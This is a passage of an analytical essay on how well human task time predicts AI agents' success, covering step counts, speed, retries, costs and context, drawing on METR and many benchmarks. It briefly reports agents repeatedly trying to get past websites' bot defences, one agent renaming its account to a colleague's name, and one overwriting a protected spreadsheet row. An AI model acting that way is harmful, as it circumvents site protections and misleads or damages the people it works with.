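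The differences are larger still when each model runs in its own scaffold. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems from scientists, with no time limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median run time, 19.5 hours, but the lowest median step count, 261, compared with 4,409 for Kimi-K3. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how the scaffolds count steps, and warn against comparing the counts across agents.

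Token counts have the same problem. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, the median run used 7.6 million tokens, but the models generated only about 0.5% of all tokens. Most of the rest was earlier material that the scaffold resent with every call. Total tokens varied by an order of magnitude between scaffolds. Generated tokens are a better measure, but they include reasoning, and a model can reason at length about one choice.

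### Agents and people do the same task differently

METR reports that when its agents succeed at software tasks, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would write and revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. This seems to conflict with the long logs from computer use. METR gives no counts with this observation, but it publishes the raw data from its runs, so other researchers could check how the number of actions changes with human time.

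Agents tend to take more steps than necessary on desktop tasks. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) had people work out a path through each OSWorld task and compared 16 agents with those paths. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps. METR's remark covers only successful runs, which could explain some of the contrast, but the difference in tools probably explains more. A script can change a thousand files in one action, while working through menus takes a separate action for each click.

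Agents work in both ways on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, files and direct calls to applications, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about the same share on the visible interface. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 making far fewer tool calls, although the two models also differ in other ways.

Agents also leave out some of what people do. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) reports that agents make fewer corrections than people and often omit side goals such as seeking help or closing extra windows. The omitted actions add to human time but not to the agent's step count. If they take up a larger share of long tasks than of short ones, steps would grow more slowly than human time, even if the steps for the core work grew in proportion to the time people spend on it.

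### Why a logged step is not an error-prone decision

Many logged steps carry almost no risk. In OSWorld 2.0, 13.9% of all actions were waits. Opus 4.7 also got into loops of retries, resets and redundant checks in 98 of its 108 runs. One agent in *SWE-Marathon* made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

Some of these steps result from mistakes, which makes it a problem to use the step count as $n$ in the compounding formula. The formula treats the number of decisions and the error rate as separate quantities, but an agent with a higher error rate also takes more steps. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this with Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld. At low reasoning effort, it took 56 steps per task and scored 33.6%, partly because it kept trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. At medium effort, it took 32.5 steps per task on the same tasks and scored 57.6%.

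*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn 20 operations into 80. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the 98 actions in the log, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

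That run is extreme, but the mistakes that cause failures often come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, read 95 failed runs and locate the first fault that led to each failure. The median position was 18% of the way through, so in a typical failed run most of the logged steps come after that fault.

Other steps contain several dangerous choices at once, like the call that wrote the munge_data script. GPT-5.5 failed this way on an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders. It edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Someone entering the purchases by hand would have taken many more steps and had the protected row in view.

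Subgoals might match decisions more closely than steps do. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer-use tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, and each subgoal depends on the ones before it. Human annotators labelled every step of an agent's run on each task. Their 67,264 labels, at four per step, come to about 55 steps per task, or six per subgoal. The ratio varies widely, because Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 steps that were irrelevant to any subgoal and still completed every subgoal.

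*Interlock* (2026) has the largest comparison of this kind. Each of its 3,278 tasks comes with a list of separate conditions that the result must satisfy, which is close to what Sourbut meant by the requirements in a task. Tasks with more conditions tended to take agents more turns, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the two always rise together. The correlation between the number of conditions and the number of tokens was 0.34.

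When Lee and colleagues compared the same agent's work on different research problems, the association between the number of steps and the share of requirements met was almost exactly zero. If every step were another chance to fail, the agent might be expected to do worse on problems where it took more steps. However, with only 15 problems they could have missed a moderate effect, and extra steps spent on checking could also have offset the extra risk.

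A power of 0.6 for steps therefore doesn't determine how fast the number of decisions grows. If the additional steps on long tasks are mostly waiting and retries, decisions would grow even more slowly than steps. But if agents write longer scripts on long tasks, and so make more choices in each step, decisions could grow faster than steps, perhaps as fast as human time.

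## Does it matter that agents work at different speeds?

An agent's speed has no effect on its chance of success if all the risk comes from its decisions. Speed matters when the world changes while the agent is thinking, when a time limit cuts a run short, or when the agent can use spare time for more attempts.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. An agent might finish the same task in ten minutes or in an afternoon. METR doesn't publish the agents' times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the exact setup.

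### Faster at writing code, slower at clicking

METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks the agents complete, mainly because agents take fewer actions but also because many of them write code much faster than engineers do.

Agents look much slower on everyday web tasks. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 153 tasks on live websites, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job, and blocked the final request so that no order or application went through. People took a median of 266 seconds.

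| | Success rate | Median seconds, all runs | Median seconds, successful runs | Runs that failed at the 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 593 | 698 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 621 | 669 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1,734 | 1,089 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 720 | 605 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 577 | 594 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 931 | 646 | 35.3% |
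| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 196 | 437 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 456 | 313 | 7.2% |

Six of the eight models had median times between 577 and 1,734 seconds, about two to six and a half times the human median. GPT-5.4 looks faster than people only because it usually gave up early, after a median of four tool calls. METR's remark covers only successful runs, but that doesn't explain the difference, since every model's median time on successful runs was also longer than people's.

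*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap on much smaller tasks. Its 2,910 tasks each involve one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider, and take a person an average of 4.8 seconds and 2.7 steps. The fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as the matched human on the tasks it solved, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long.

The gap in steps was much smaller. On a subset of 278 tasks, successful agents took between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many actions as people. GPT-5.4 mini, working from screenshots alone, took 1.27 times as many actions but 3.9 times as long, so it spent roughly three times as long on each action. This estimate is rough because the two ratios come from different sets of tasks. When Guan and colleagues repeated their runs, average durations changed by up to 11 seconds, while average action counts changed by at most 0.4. They therefore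 base their claims about efficiency on actions, for much the same reason that METR doesn't publish times.

These results are compatible with METR's. A person needs less than two seconds for a step on ComponentBench, while an agent has to send a screenshot to a model and wait for the reply. That wait hardly matters if the reply is a script that would take a person 20 minutes to write. No single conversion between agent time and human time works for both kinds of task.

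### Why speed cancels out

Suppose an agent takes $\tau$ minutes by the clock to do a task with a human time of $T$ minutes, so that it works $k = T/\tau$ times as fast as a person. If its hazard rate is $\lambda$ per human minute, then it is $k\lambda$ per minute of its own time. Over the whole run, the speed cancels:

$$S = e^{-(k\lambda)\tau} = e^{-\lambda T}$$

Suppose two agents each have a half-life of one human hour. On a task that takes a human an hour, one agent takes ten minutes and the other takes three hours. The faster agent's risk of failure per minute of its own time is 18 times higher, but it is exposed to that risk for one-eighteenth as long, so both agents succeed half the time. Moving a model to faster hardware would likewise leave its success rate unchanged, because the model would make the same decisions sooner.

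The reason for an agent's speed can still matter. An agent that is fast because it skips actions a person would take may also make fewer error-prone decisions, which would raise its success rate. An agent could also be fast because it skips checks, which would lower its success rate, and running time alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### When the clock matters

The cancellation fails if waiting is itself risky. The moving pop-up in *OSWorld 2.0* can shift before the agent's click lands, and six of the benchmark's tasks involve screens that change like this. *OSWorld 2.0* points out that every turn adds delay, during which the interface can shift again.

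We can add this risk to the formula. If $\mu$ is the chance, per minute by the clock, that a change in the world ruins the attempt, then

$$S = e^{-\lambda T - \mu\tau}$$

Suppose such a change happens once every ten hours on average. The agent that takes ten minutes would now succeed 49% of the time, and the agent that takes three hours would succeed 37% of the time, even though they make equally good decisions.

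According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for web agents, coding and customer support pause the environment while the model decides. These benchmarks don't measure how an agent's speed affects its results. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) runs the same 180 game tasks with the clock paused, in real time and at accelerated speed. When the game runs in real time, Mario may keep moving toward an enemy while the model decides whether to jump, so a good decision can come too late.

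*ARE* (2025), which introduces the Gaia2 benchmark, separates speed from judgement in a different way. By default, the benchmark's simulated clock advances by the time the model takes to respond. In a second mode, each action advances the clock by exactly one second, however long the model thinks. Comparing the two modes showed that speed significantly affects scores on time-sensitive tasks. Long thinking improved the models' choices but made their actions late.

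Speed also matters when runs have a time limit. At least half of GLM-5's successful runs on *ClawBench* took 1,089 seconds (about 18 minutes) or more, so a 15-minute limit would have cut its success rate from 24% to 12% or less, even if it made the same decisions. But more time won't necessarily make a failing run succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that many failures were unproductive loops, such as repeated attempts to get past a website's defences against bots.

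METR limits both the time and the tokens in its runs, and its staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. The choice of limit can determine whether a time horizon can be calculated. Tom Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a note that METR published in July 2026, quotes a case from the UK's AI Security Institute. Without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the institute's agents succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons.

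### Using spare time for more attempts

An agent that needs ten minutes for a one-hour task can make six attempts in the time a person needs for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $m$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

An agent with a 50% success rate has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in six independent attempts. But it also has to identify a successful attempt, which it could do with a test suite that catches every mistake. If it can't tell a good result from a bad one, it has to pick an attempt blindly, and its success rate stays at 50%.

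Suppose instead that the check accepts every correct result but also one in ten wrong ones, and the agent submits the first result that passes. Its success rate after six attempts is about 90%. More attempts can't raise it above 91%, because a wrong result will sometimes pass before the agent produces a correct one.

| What the agent can rely on | One attempt | Six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect check, with independent attempts | 50% | 98% |
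| A check that accepts 10% of wrong results, with independent attempts | 50% | 90% |
| No check | 50% | 50% |
| A perfect check, but a third of tasks always fail and a third always succeed | 50% | 66% |

The last row is closer to what METR found with GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. Retries help only on the one-third of tasks where results vary from run to run, and in this example the agent succeeds on those half the time.

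Cunningham's note quotes mixed evidence on whether more attempts improve results. The success rate of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. But when answers can't be checked automatically, common ways of picking one, such as a majority vote, stop improving after several hundred samples.

Retries also cost money. If one attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of a success is $C/p$, assuming attempts are independent and someone can recognise a success. On a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, Ord's constant-hazard model implies about 1,000 attempts per success, while METR's curve with a slope of 1 implies 11. So whether very long tasks are worth retrying depends heavily on which curve is right, as well as on the cost of an attempt.

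### The dispute over cost per human hour

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at its 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. If horizons and the cost of such a task both tripled every year, the hourly cost would stay the same. If the cost rose faster than the horizons, agents would become less competitive with people even as their horizons grew.

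Ord used a METR chart that shows the horizon each agent reaches at different levels of spending. Human software engineers cost $120 an hour at best. At their cheapest points, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

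Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's trend. But the chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model, o1. Ord suspected those estimates could be several times too high.

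Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published arguments for the opposite view. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a task can cost more. The agent may be doing a larger task, which a person would also charge more to do, or it may be using more computation relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes agents less competitive. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that the second probably doesn't account for most recent progress.

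A more detailed analysis on the same blog in 2026 used METR's data to compare the cost of successful runs with the human cost of the same tasks. For tasks near each frontier model's 50% horizon, agents cost about 3% as much as people, and this percentage showed no upward trend from one model to the next. Capping agents' spending at one thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed the growth of horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

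The two analyses disagree so much because Ord's chart shows a cap on spending per task, and most tasks cost less than the cap. Raising the cap lets an agent finish some tasks much longer than its horizon, and those successes raise the fitted horizon. Ord's method in effect divides the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range under Ord's method takes a budget of over $10.

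This is a strong objection to Ord's dollar figures, and it removes most of the support for a rising trend. But the 3% figure is also biased, because it comes from successful runs, and agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success is 6% of the human cost. Checking the work could easily add more than that. If a person spends a tenth of the task's human time checking each attempt, the total rises to 26%.

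The 3% figure also doesn't carry over to work in a browser. At Ord's $120 an hour, paying a person to do the median *ClawBench* task would cost about $9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per attempt, or about $23 per success. GLM-5 cost $0.64 per attempt and $2.64 per success, which is around 30% of the human cost. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the most successful setup cost about $72 per attempt and $350 per completed task, compared with $192 for a person to do the median task. These comparisons are rough because they compare average agent costs with median human times, and $120 an hour is a high wage for much of this work.

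### Comparing people and agents at equal expenditure

A time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend. That matters little if the agent stops improving long before its bill reaches a person's wages, but more if it is still making progress at that point. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such cases, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. Below it the agent gets further for the money, and above it the person does. In Cunningham's notation,

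$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

where $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the scores that an agent and a person reach by spending $x$ dollars. The budget covers experiments as well as tokens or wages, so an agent has to pay for its own retries and checks. Delay counts only if somebody puts a price on it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the human cost of making training 1% faster at about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, enough to pay for about 22 hours of human work.

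These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The measure also requires a score that improves fairly smoothly with effort, which many tasks don't have. Once agents outperform people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross, so the expenditure horizon is undefined.

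The crossing currently exists because agents' progress slows sooner than people's. METR explains this with a model of apple picking, in which an agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has made those improvements, running it again doesn't produce the same gain, however quickly or cheaply it works.

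## How should time spent getting context be counted?

People who start a task cold spend part of the time finding out what it requires and the rest doing it. Human time is the sum of this context time, $T_c$, and the execution time, $T_e$. Using human time as a count of steps treats a minute of either kind as equally risky for an agent. If the two kinds have different hazard rates, $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_e$, the agent's success rate is

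$$S = e^{-(\lambda_c T_c + \lambda_e T_e)}$$

Suppose time spent getting context adds no risk of failure, and an agent's chance of success halves with every 45 minutes of execution. The agent would succeed at 63% of one-hour tasks that are half context and half execution, but at only 40% of those that are all execution.

How much an agent could get wrong while getting context depends on what it needs to find out. A person who has forgotten a command may need several minutes to look it up, but a model can usually produce it at once, so that time adds almost no risk of error for the agent. But an agent has to discover a codebase's unwritten rules, as a new employee would, and it may not notice that there is anything to discover. Kwa and colleagues use "context" mainly for this sort of knowledge. They give the example of a package maintainer who can guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, knows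 where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

### How baseliners spend their time

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of METR's screen recordings of baseliners to see how they spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of it reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic), even though METR designs its tasks to need little context.

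Two ten-minute tasks could therefore leave 7.5 minutes and 2.5 minutes for everything other than instructions and submission, a threefold difference that the total human time doesn't show. Agents have to read the instructions too, and some fail because they misread them. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972 and looked only at buildings completed in that year. The risk of such mistakes depends on how easy the instructions are to misread, which may have little to do with how long a person spends reading them.

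METR times its shortest tasks differently. For the 66 "software atomic actions", the timer starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer. METR's usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds, which would make up most of the measured time for a two-second task. The people doing these tasks are also METR employees, not contractors. So METR's scale leaves most context time out of tasks shorter than a minute and includes it in longer ones.

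Putting both on one scale widens the gap between them. Suppose getting context would have added 20 seconds to each of the shortest tasks. GPT-2's horizon would then be about 22 seconds instead of two, and the growth from GPT-2 to o3's 110 minutes would be 8.2 doublings instead of 11.7. Over the same number of years, each doubling would take about 40% longer. This is a rough comparison of two endpoints with an invented overhead, and the more recent trend doesn't depend on that overhead. When Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks and used only models from 2023 to 2025, they found a doubling time of 172 days, somewhat shorter than the 207 days of the full trend.

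Context time might also help explain why Fithian's fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the time spent on instructions varies a lot between short tasks, total time is a poor measure of the remaining work. If every task had the same overhead, difficulty should instead rise steeply with total time. With five minutes of overhead, for example, doubling the human time from six minutes to 12 would multiply the remaining work by seven. The flat stretch fits a variable overhead better, though other differences between tasks could also produce it.

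### The same issues, done by maintainers and contractors

METR tested the effect of context directly on five issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of its own code repositories, all of them real work its staff needed done. Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, gave some of the issues to outside contractors, and ran three models from 2024 on all of them. The issues were too recent for the models to have seen the answers in training. One issue described two separate pieces of work, so they split it in two.

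Maintainers scored the results by hand, as they would when reviewing a colleague's proposed change. A score of 1 meant they could merge the result as it was, 0.75 meant they could merge it despite small flaws, 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first, and 0 meant it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. Each model's figure is its average score over 5 to 12 runs.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time and score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
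|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes, 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 minutes | Not available | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | Not available | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio comes from Issue 8, where the contractor's change wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes, so the true ratio for that issue is probably higher. The other three ratios are between 14 and 19, although the contractor on Issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version of the task. Four comparisons are too few to establish a general ratio, but they show that human time can differ by more than a factor of ten depending on who does the work.

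Kwa and colleagues concluded that the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, and about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The half-life rule, under which the success rate halves with each additional horizon's worth of human time, gives a rough check. This table averages the predictions over the four issues that have both times:

| Agent | 50% horizon | Prediction from maintainers' times | Prediction from contractors' times | Average score |
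|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 57% | 0.2% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 82% | 13% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 86% | 21% | 0.43 |

All three agents' results fall between the two predictions, closer to the one based on contractors' times. Issue 10 would be further evidence against using the maintainers' times, which imply that o1 had a 70% chance of success on that issue, though it scored zero in every run.

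Both predictions can be badly wrong on individual issues, which the averages don't show. Issue 1 was a crash in a data pipeline. The maintainer's time of five minutes implies a 91% success rate for o1, and the contractor's 81 minutes imply 24%. o1's average score was 0.875, so the maintainer's time looks right. Issue 11 was a request for simple comments in ten Python files. It also took a maintainer five minutes, again implying 91%, while the contractor's 93 minutes imply 19%. o1 scored zero in all eight runs on this issue, so here the contractor's time looks right.

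An average score is not a success rate, though. On this scale, six runs can average 0.875 only with five scores of 1 and one of 0.25, or three of 1 and three of 0.75. So o1 succeeded in five or six of its six runs if success means a change that maintainers could merge, and in three or five if it means a perfect score. Even the lowest of these, three of six, or 50%, is about twice the 24% that the contractor's time implies.

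A time horizon describes an average over many tasks, so two issues can't refute either measure. But the people's times on Issues 1 and 11 were too similar to explain the difference, so it makes sense to look for another cause.

### Unwritten rules

According to Kwa and colleagues, contractors often didn't know the repository's tools and techniques, and asked themselves things like "what is bootstrapping again?" The models knew those things but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. This could explain the contrast between the two issues. Issue 1 included the full error message, which named the pipeline stage and the path that didn't exist. If the contractor spent much of the 81 minutes learning how the pipeline tool worked, that time didn't add steps where o1 could fail.

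Later work shows more precisely how missing context can make an attempt fail. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 on tasks from specialised codebases, and the agent solved 19.1% of them. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution depends on, which would spare a person much of the searching, raised its success rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of the relevant knowledge brought a further relative gain of only 4.8%.

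One of their examples is a function that sets up a system for searching documents and answering questions about them. The agent's version ran without errors but failed every test, because it broke two unwritten rules. The project adds a standard template to users' queries before converting them to vectors, so the function had to add the same template to the documents. The function also had to register the language model in a shared directory, because other parts of the system look for it there and use a default model if they don't find it. The agent never looked for either rule, and its reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed it was missing information.

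The agent spent no time on these two decisions, though it could easily have got either one wrong. A maintainer would also spend no time on them, having learned the rules on earlier work, but a newcomer might spend an hour finding those rules. The newcomer's context time therefore reflects a risk of error that the maintainer's time leaves out, which is a good reason to prefer times from contractors, who are new to the project, for work like this.

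Jiang and colleagues go further and call missing tacit knowledge the root cause of the failures. Their experiment doesn't fully separate this from ordinary lack of skill, since an agent that fails even with the right code might be bad at using it. Better evidence comes from having the agent first practise by rewriting existing functions in the same codebase, comparing its results with the originals and storing what it learns from the differences. With this preparation, it solved 16.7% more tasks, in relative terms, than the best competing method. An agent can therefore do some of its onboarding before a task starts, as the maintainers had, and the time for the task includes neither party's preparation.

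Agents also differ in how well they cope with unfamiliar material. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compared six agents that had similar scores on mainstream coding benchmarks. Their scores differed much more on four obscure programming languages, especially Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Context that takes a human the same number of minutes to get can evidently be much riskier for one agent than for another, so a single conversion from human minutes to decisions won't work for all of them.

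Making context harder for people to find can help an agent. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of research files, replacing the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removing the report's name from the question. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53. The half-life rule predicts that o1's success rate would fall from 65% to 39%, but the observed rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the name in the file was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly. People spent almost all of the extra 29 minutes getting context, but the agent's risk of failure fell because the change removed one bad decision.

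### When maintainers' times work

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), maintainers' times predicted an agent's results quite well. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. With the agent's horizon of 59 minutes, the half-life rule predicts 40% for a 1.3-hour task. The close match is partly luck, because the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 19% to 57%. But if contractors had taken ten times as long as the maintainers, their times would have predicted almost no successes.

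These projects are well documented and their developers discuss them in public, so an agent could read much of the context that METR's own repository may have lacked. The method of scoring also matters. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none that maintainers could have merged as they were. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a change. These shortcomings mostly concern a project's standards, which maintainers know well and the tests don't check.

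The two experiments are consistent because they measured different things. Maintainers in the first judged whether they could merge the work, and context mattered a great deal, while the 38% in the second measures whether the code functioned. In a larger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and reported that the maintainers would not merge many of the changes that passed the tests.

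The 18 issues came from a randomised trial of experienced developers working on their own repositories. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Willison, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. A time horizon of about an hour had seemed to suggest that the tools would help more. But that hour is based on how long METR's contractors took, and people who already know their code need much less time for the same work.

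### How leaving out familiarisation halves a doubling time

SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source projects. Its annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues used these estimates to calculate time horizons for models released up to late 2024. These horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

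METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes at least part of the gap to leaving out familiarisation time. Getting to know a codebase may take most of the time on a short task but only a small part of it on a long one. Excluding that time cuts the length of short tasks by a much larger proportion, so there are more doublings between them and the long ones.

METR checked the estimates by timing baseliners on six of the issues. The annotators had estimated that four of these would take under 15 minutes, which METR converts to 3.9 minutes. Baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on those four, with a geometric mean of 32.9. For issues estimated at one to four hours, the converted estimate was 120 minutes and the baseliners averaged 131.6.

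| | Short issues | Long issues | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' estimates, familiarisation left out | 3.9 minutes | 120 minutes | 31-fold | 4.9 |
| Baseliners' times, familiarisation included | 32.9 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 4-fold | 2.0 |

An agent that progressed from the short issues to the long ones would go through nearly two and a half times as many doublings on the annotators' scale. That is more than enough to explain the difference between 70 and 143 days. Six issues are too few to be conclusive, and the annotators might have been too optimistic about easy fixes. But most of the benchmark's tasks are of the length where familiarisation matters most. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the annotators rated 39% at under 15 minutes and another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour.

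The horizons of the weakest models contribute to the fast trend too. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. The 50-second figure is an extrapolation, since METR treats even the shortest issues in SWE-bench Verified as taking 3.9 minutes. But o1 had a slightly longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified (51 minutes) than on METR's tasks (39 minutes).

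If getting context made every task take ten times as long, doubling times would not change. Context affects the trend because its share of the total time changes with task length. ErnestScribbler found that an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is reassuring about errors that affect short and long tasks alike, but less so about context. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR might have assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, a similar problem that the available data couldn't test.

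### Whose time should set the length of a task?

METR uses people who, like agents, lack context as its reference. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. This gives people and agents a similar starting point, and it fits the average results on METR's own issues.

An employer who wants to know what an agent could take over from existing staff has to convert contractor time into staff time. At the ratios METR found, two hours of a contractor's time corresponds to between seven and 24 minutes of a maintainer's. Those ratios would be far too high for long projects. If a newcomer needs 76 extra minutes, as on Issue 1, a five-minute fix takes 16 times as long but a 40-hour project takes only 3% longer, although longer projects usually require more learning. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that onboarding lasts from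 a few weeks to more than a year, and suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire context as an employee does. On tasks that long, acquiring context is part of the work that the horizon measures.

A second approach, which METR already uses, is to choose tasks that need little context. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein explains that the measure is meant to factor out expertise. Rein thinks of what remains as something like the number of actions a task requires, but calls this idea "problematic and mushy" and expects it only to correlate with human time. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may need about as long as people multiplying two-digit numbers, even though the equation requires much more knowledge. Timing only people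 who already have the knowledge hides that difference, which may be desirable when the model has the knowledge too.

Tasks that need little context are also unlike most work. Epoch AI gives the example of email, which takes people minutes to write but remains largely unautomated. A model can write a good email quickly, but it may not know the user's schedule, what somebody said at a meeting or whether the user wants the job on offer. More recently, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Not knowing what METR's researchers needed could also explain this result, which the article attributes to weak judgement.

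The remaining option is to report two times for each task, one from someone who knows the project and one from someone who doesn't. Samuel Albanie proposed a study along these lines in response to METR's paper. Albanie attributes the gap between contractors and maintainers mainly to onboarding, which the maintainers had already done. Models take in text far faster than people, but they rarely get the chat threads, emails, plans and records of earlier work that employees learn from. Albanie expected horizons to rise sharply once models got this material.

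Supplying all of that context is hard. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens can hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months of it would take ten billion tokens. Unwritten rules may not appear in the records. Collecting two completion times for each task would also cost more than collecting one, and METR's self-contained tasks have no maintainers to time.

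Knowing both times would not have been enough to predict which of METR's issues o1 would solve. The times were 5 and 81 minutes for Issue 1 and 5 and 93 minutes for Issue 11, but o1 nearly always produced a mergeable change for one issue and never did for the other. It would be more useful to separate the time a newcomer spends on things any expert could look up from the time spent learning about the particular project. METR's screen recordings might already contain enough information to estimate both.

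## How well does human time predict whether an agent fails?

Human time could predict an agent's risk of failure well even if it is a poor estimate of the number of steps. On METR's software tasks, it predicts an agent's average success rate well over a wide range of task lengths, but it doesn't predict well whether the agent will fail a particular task. For some other kinds of work, it predicts very little.

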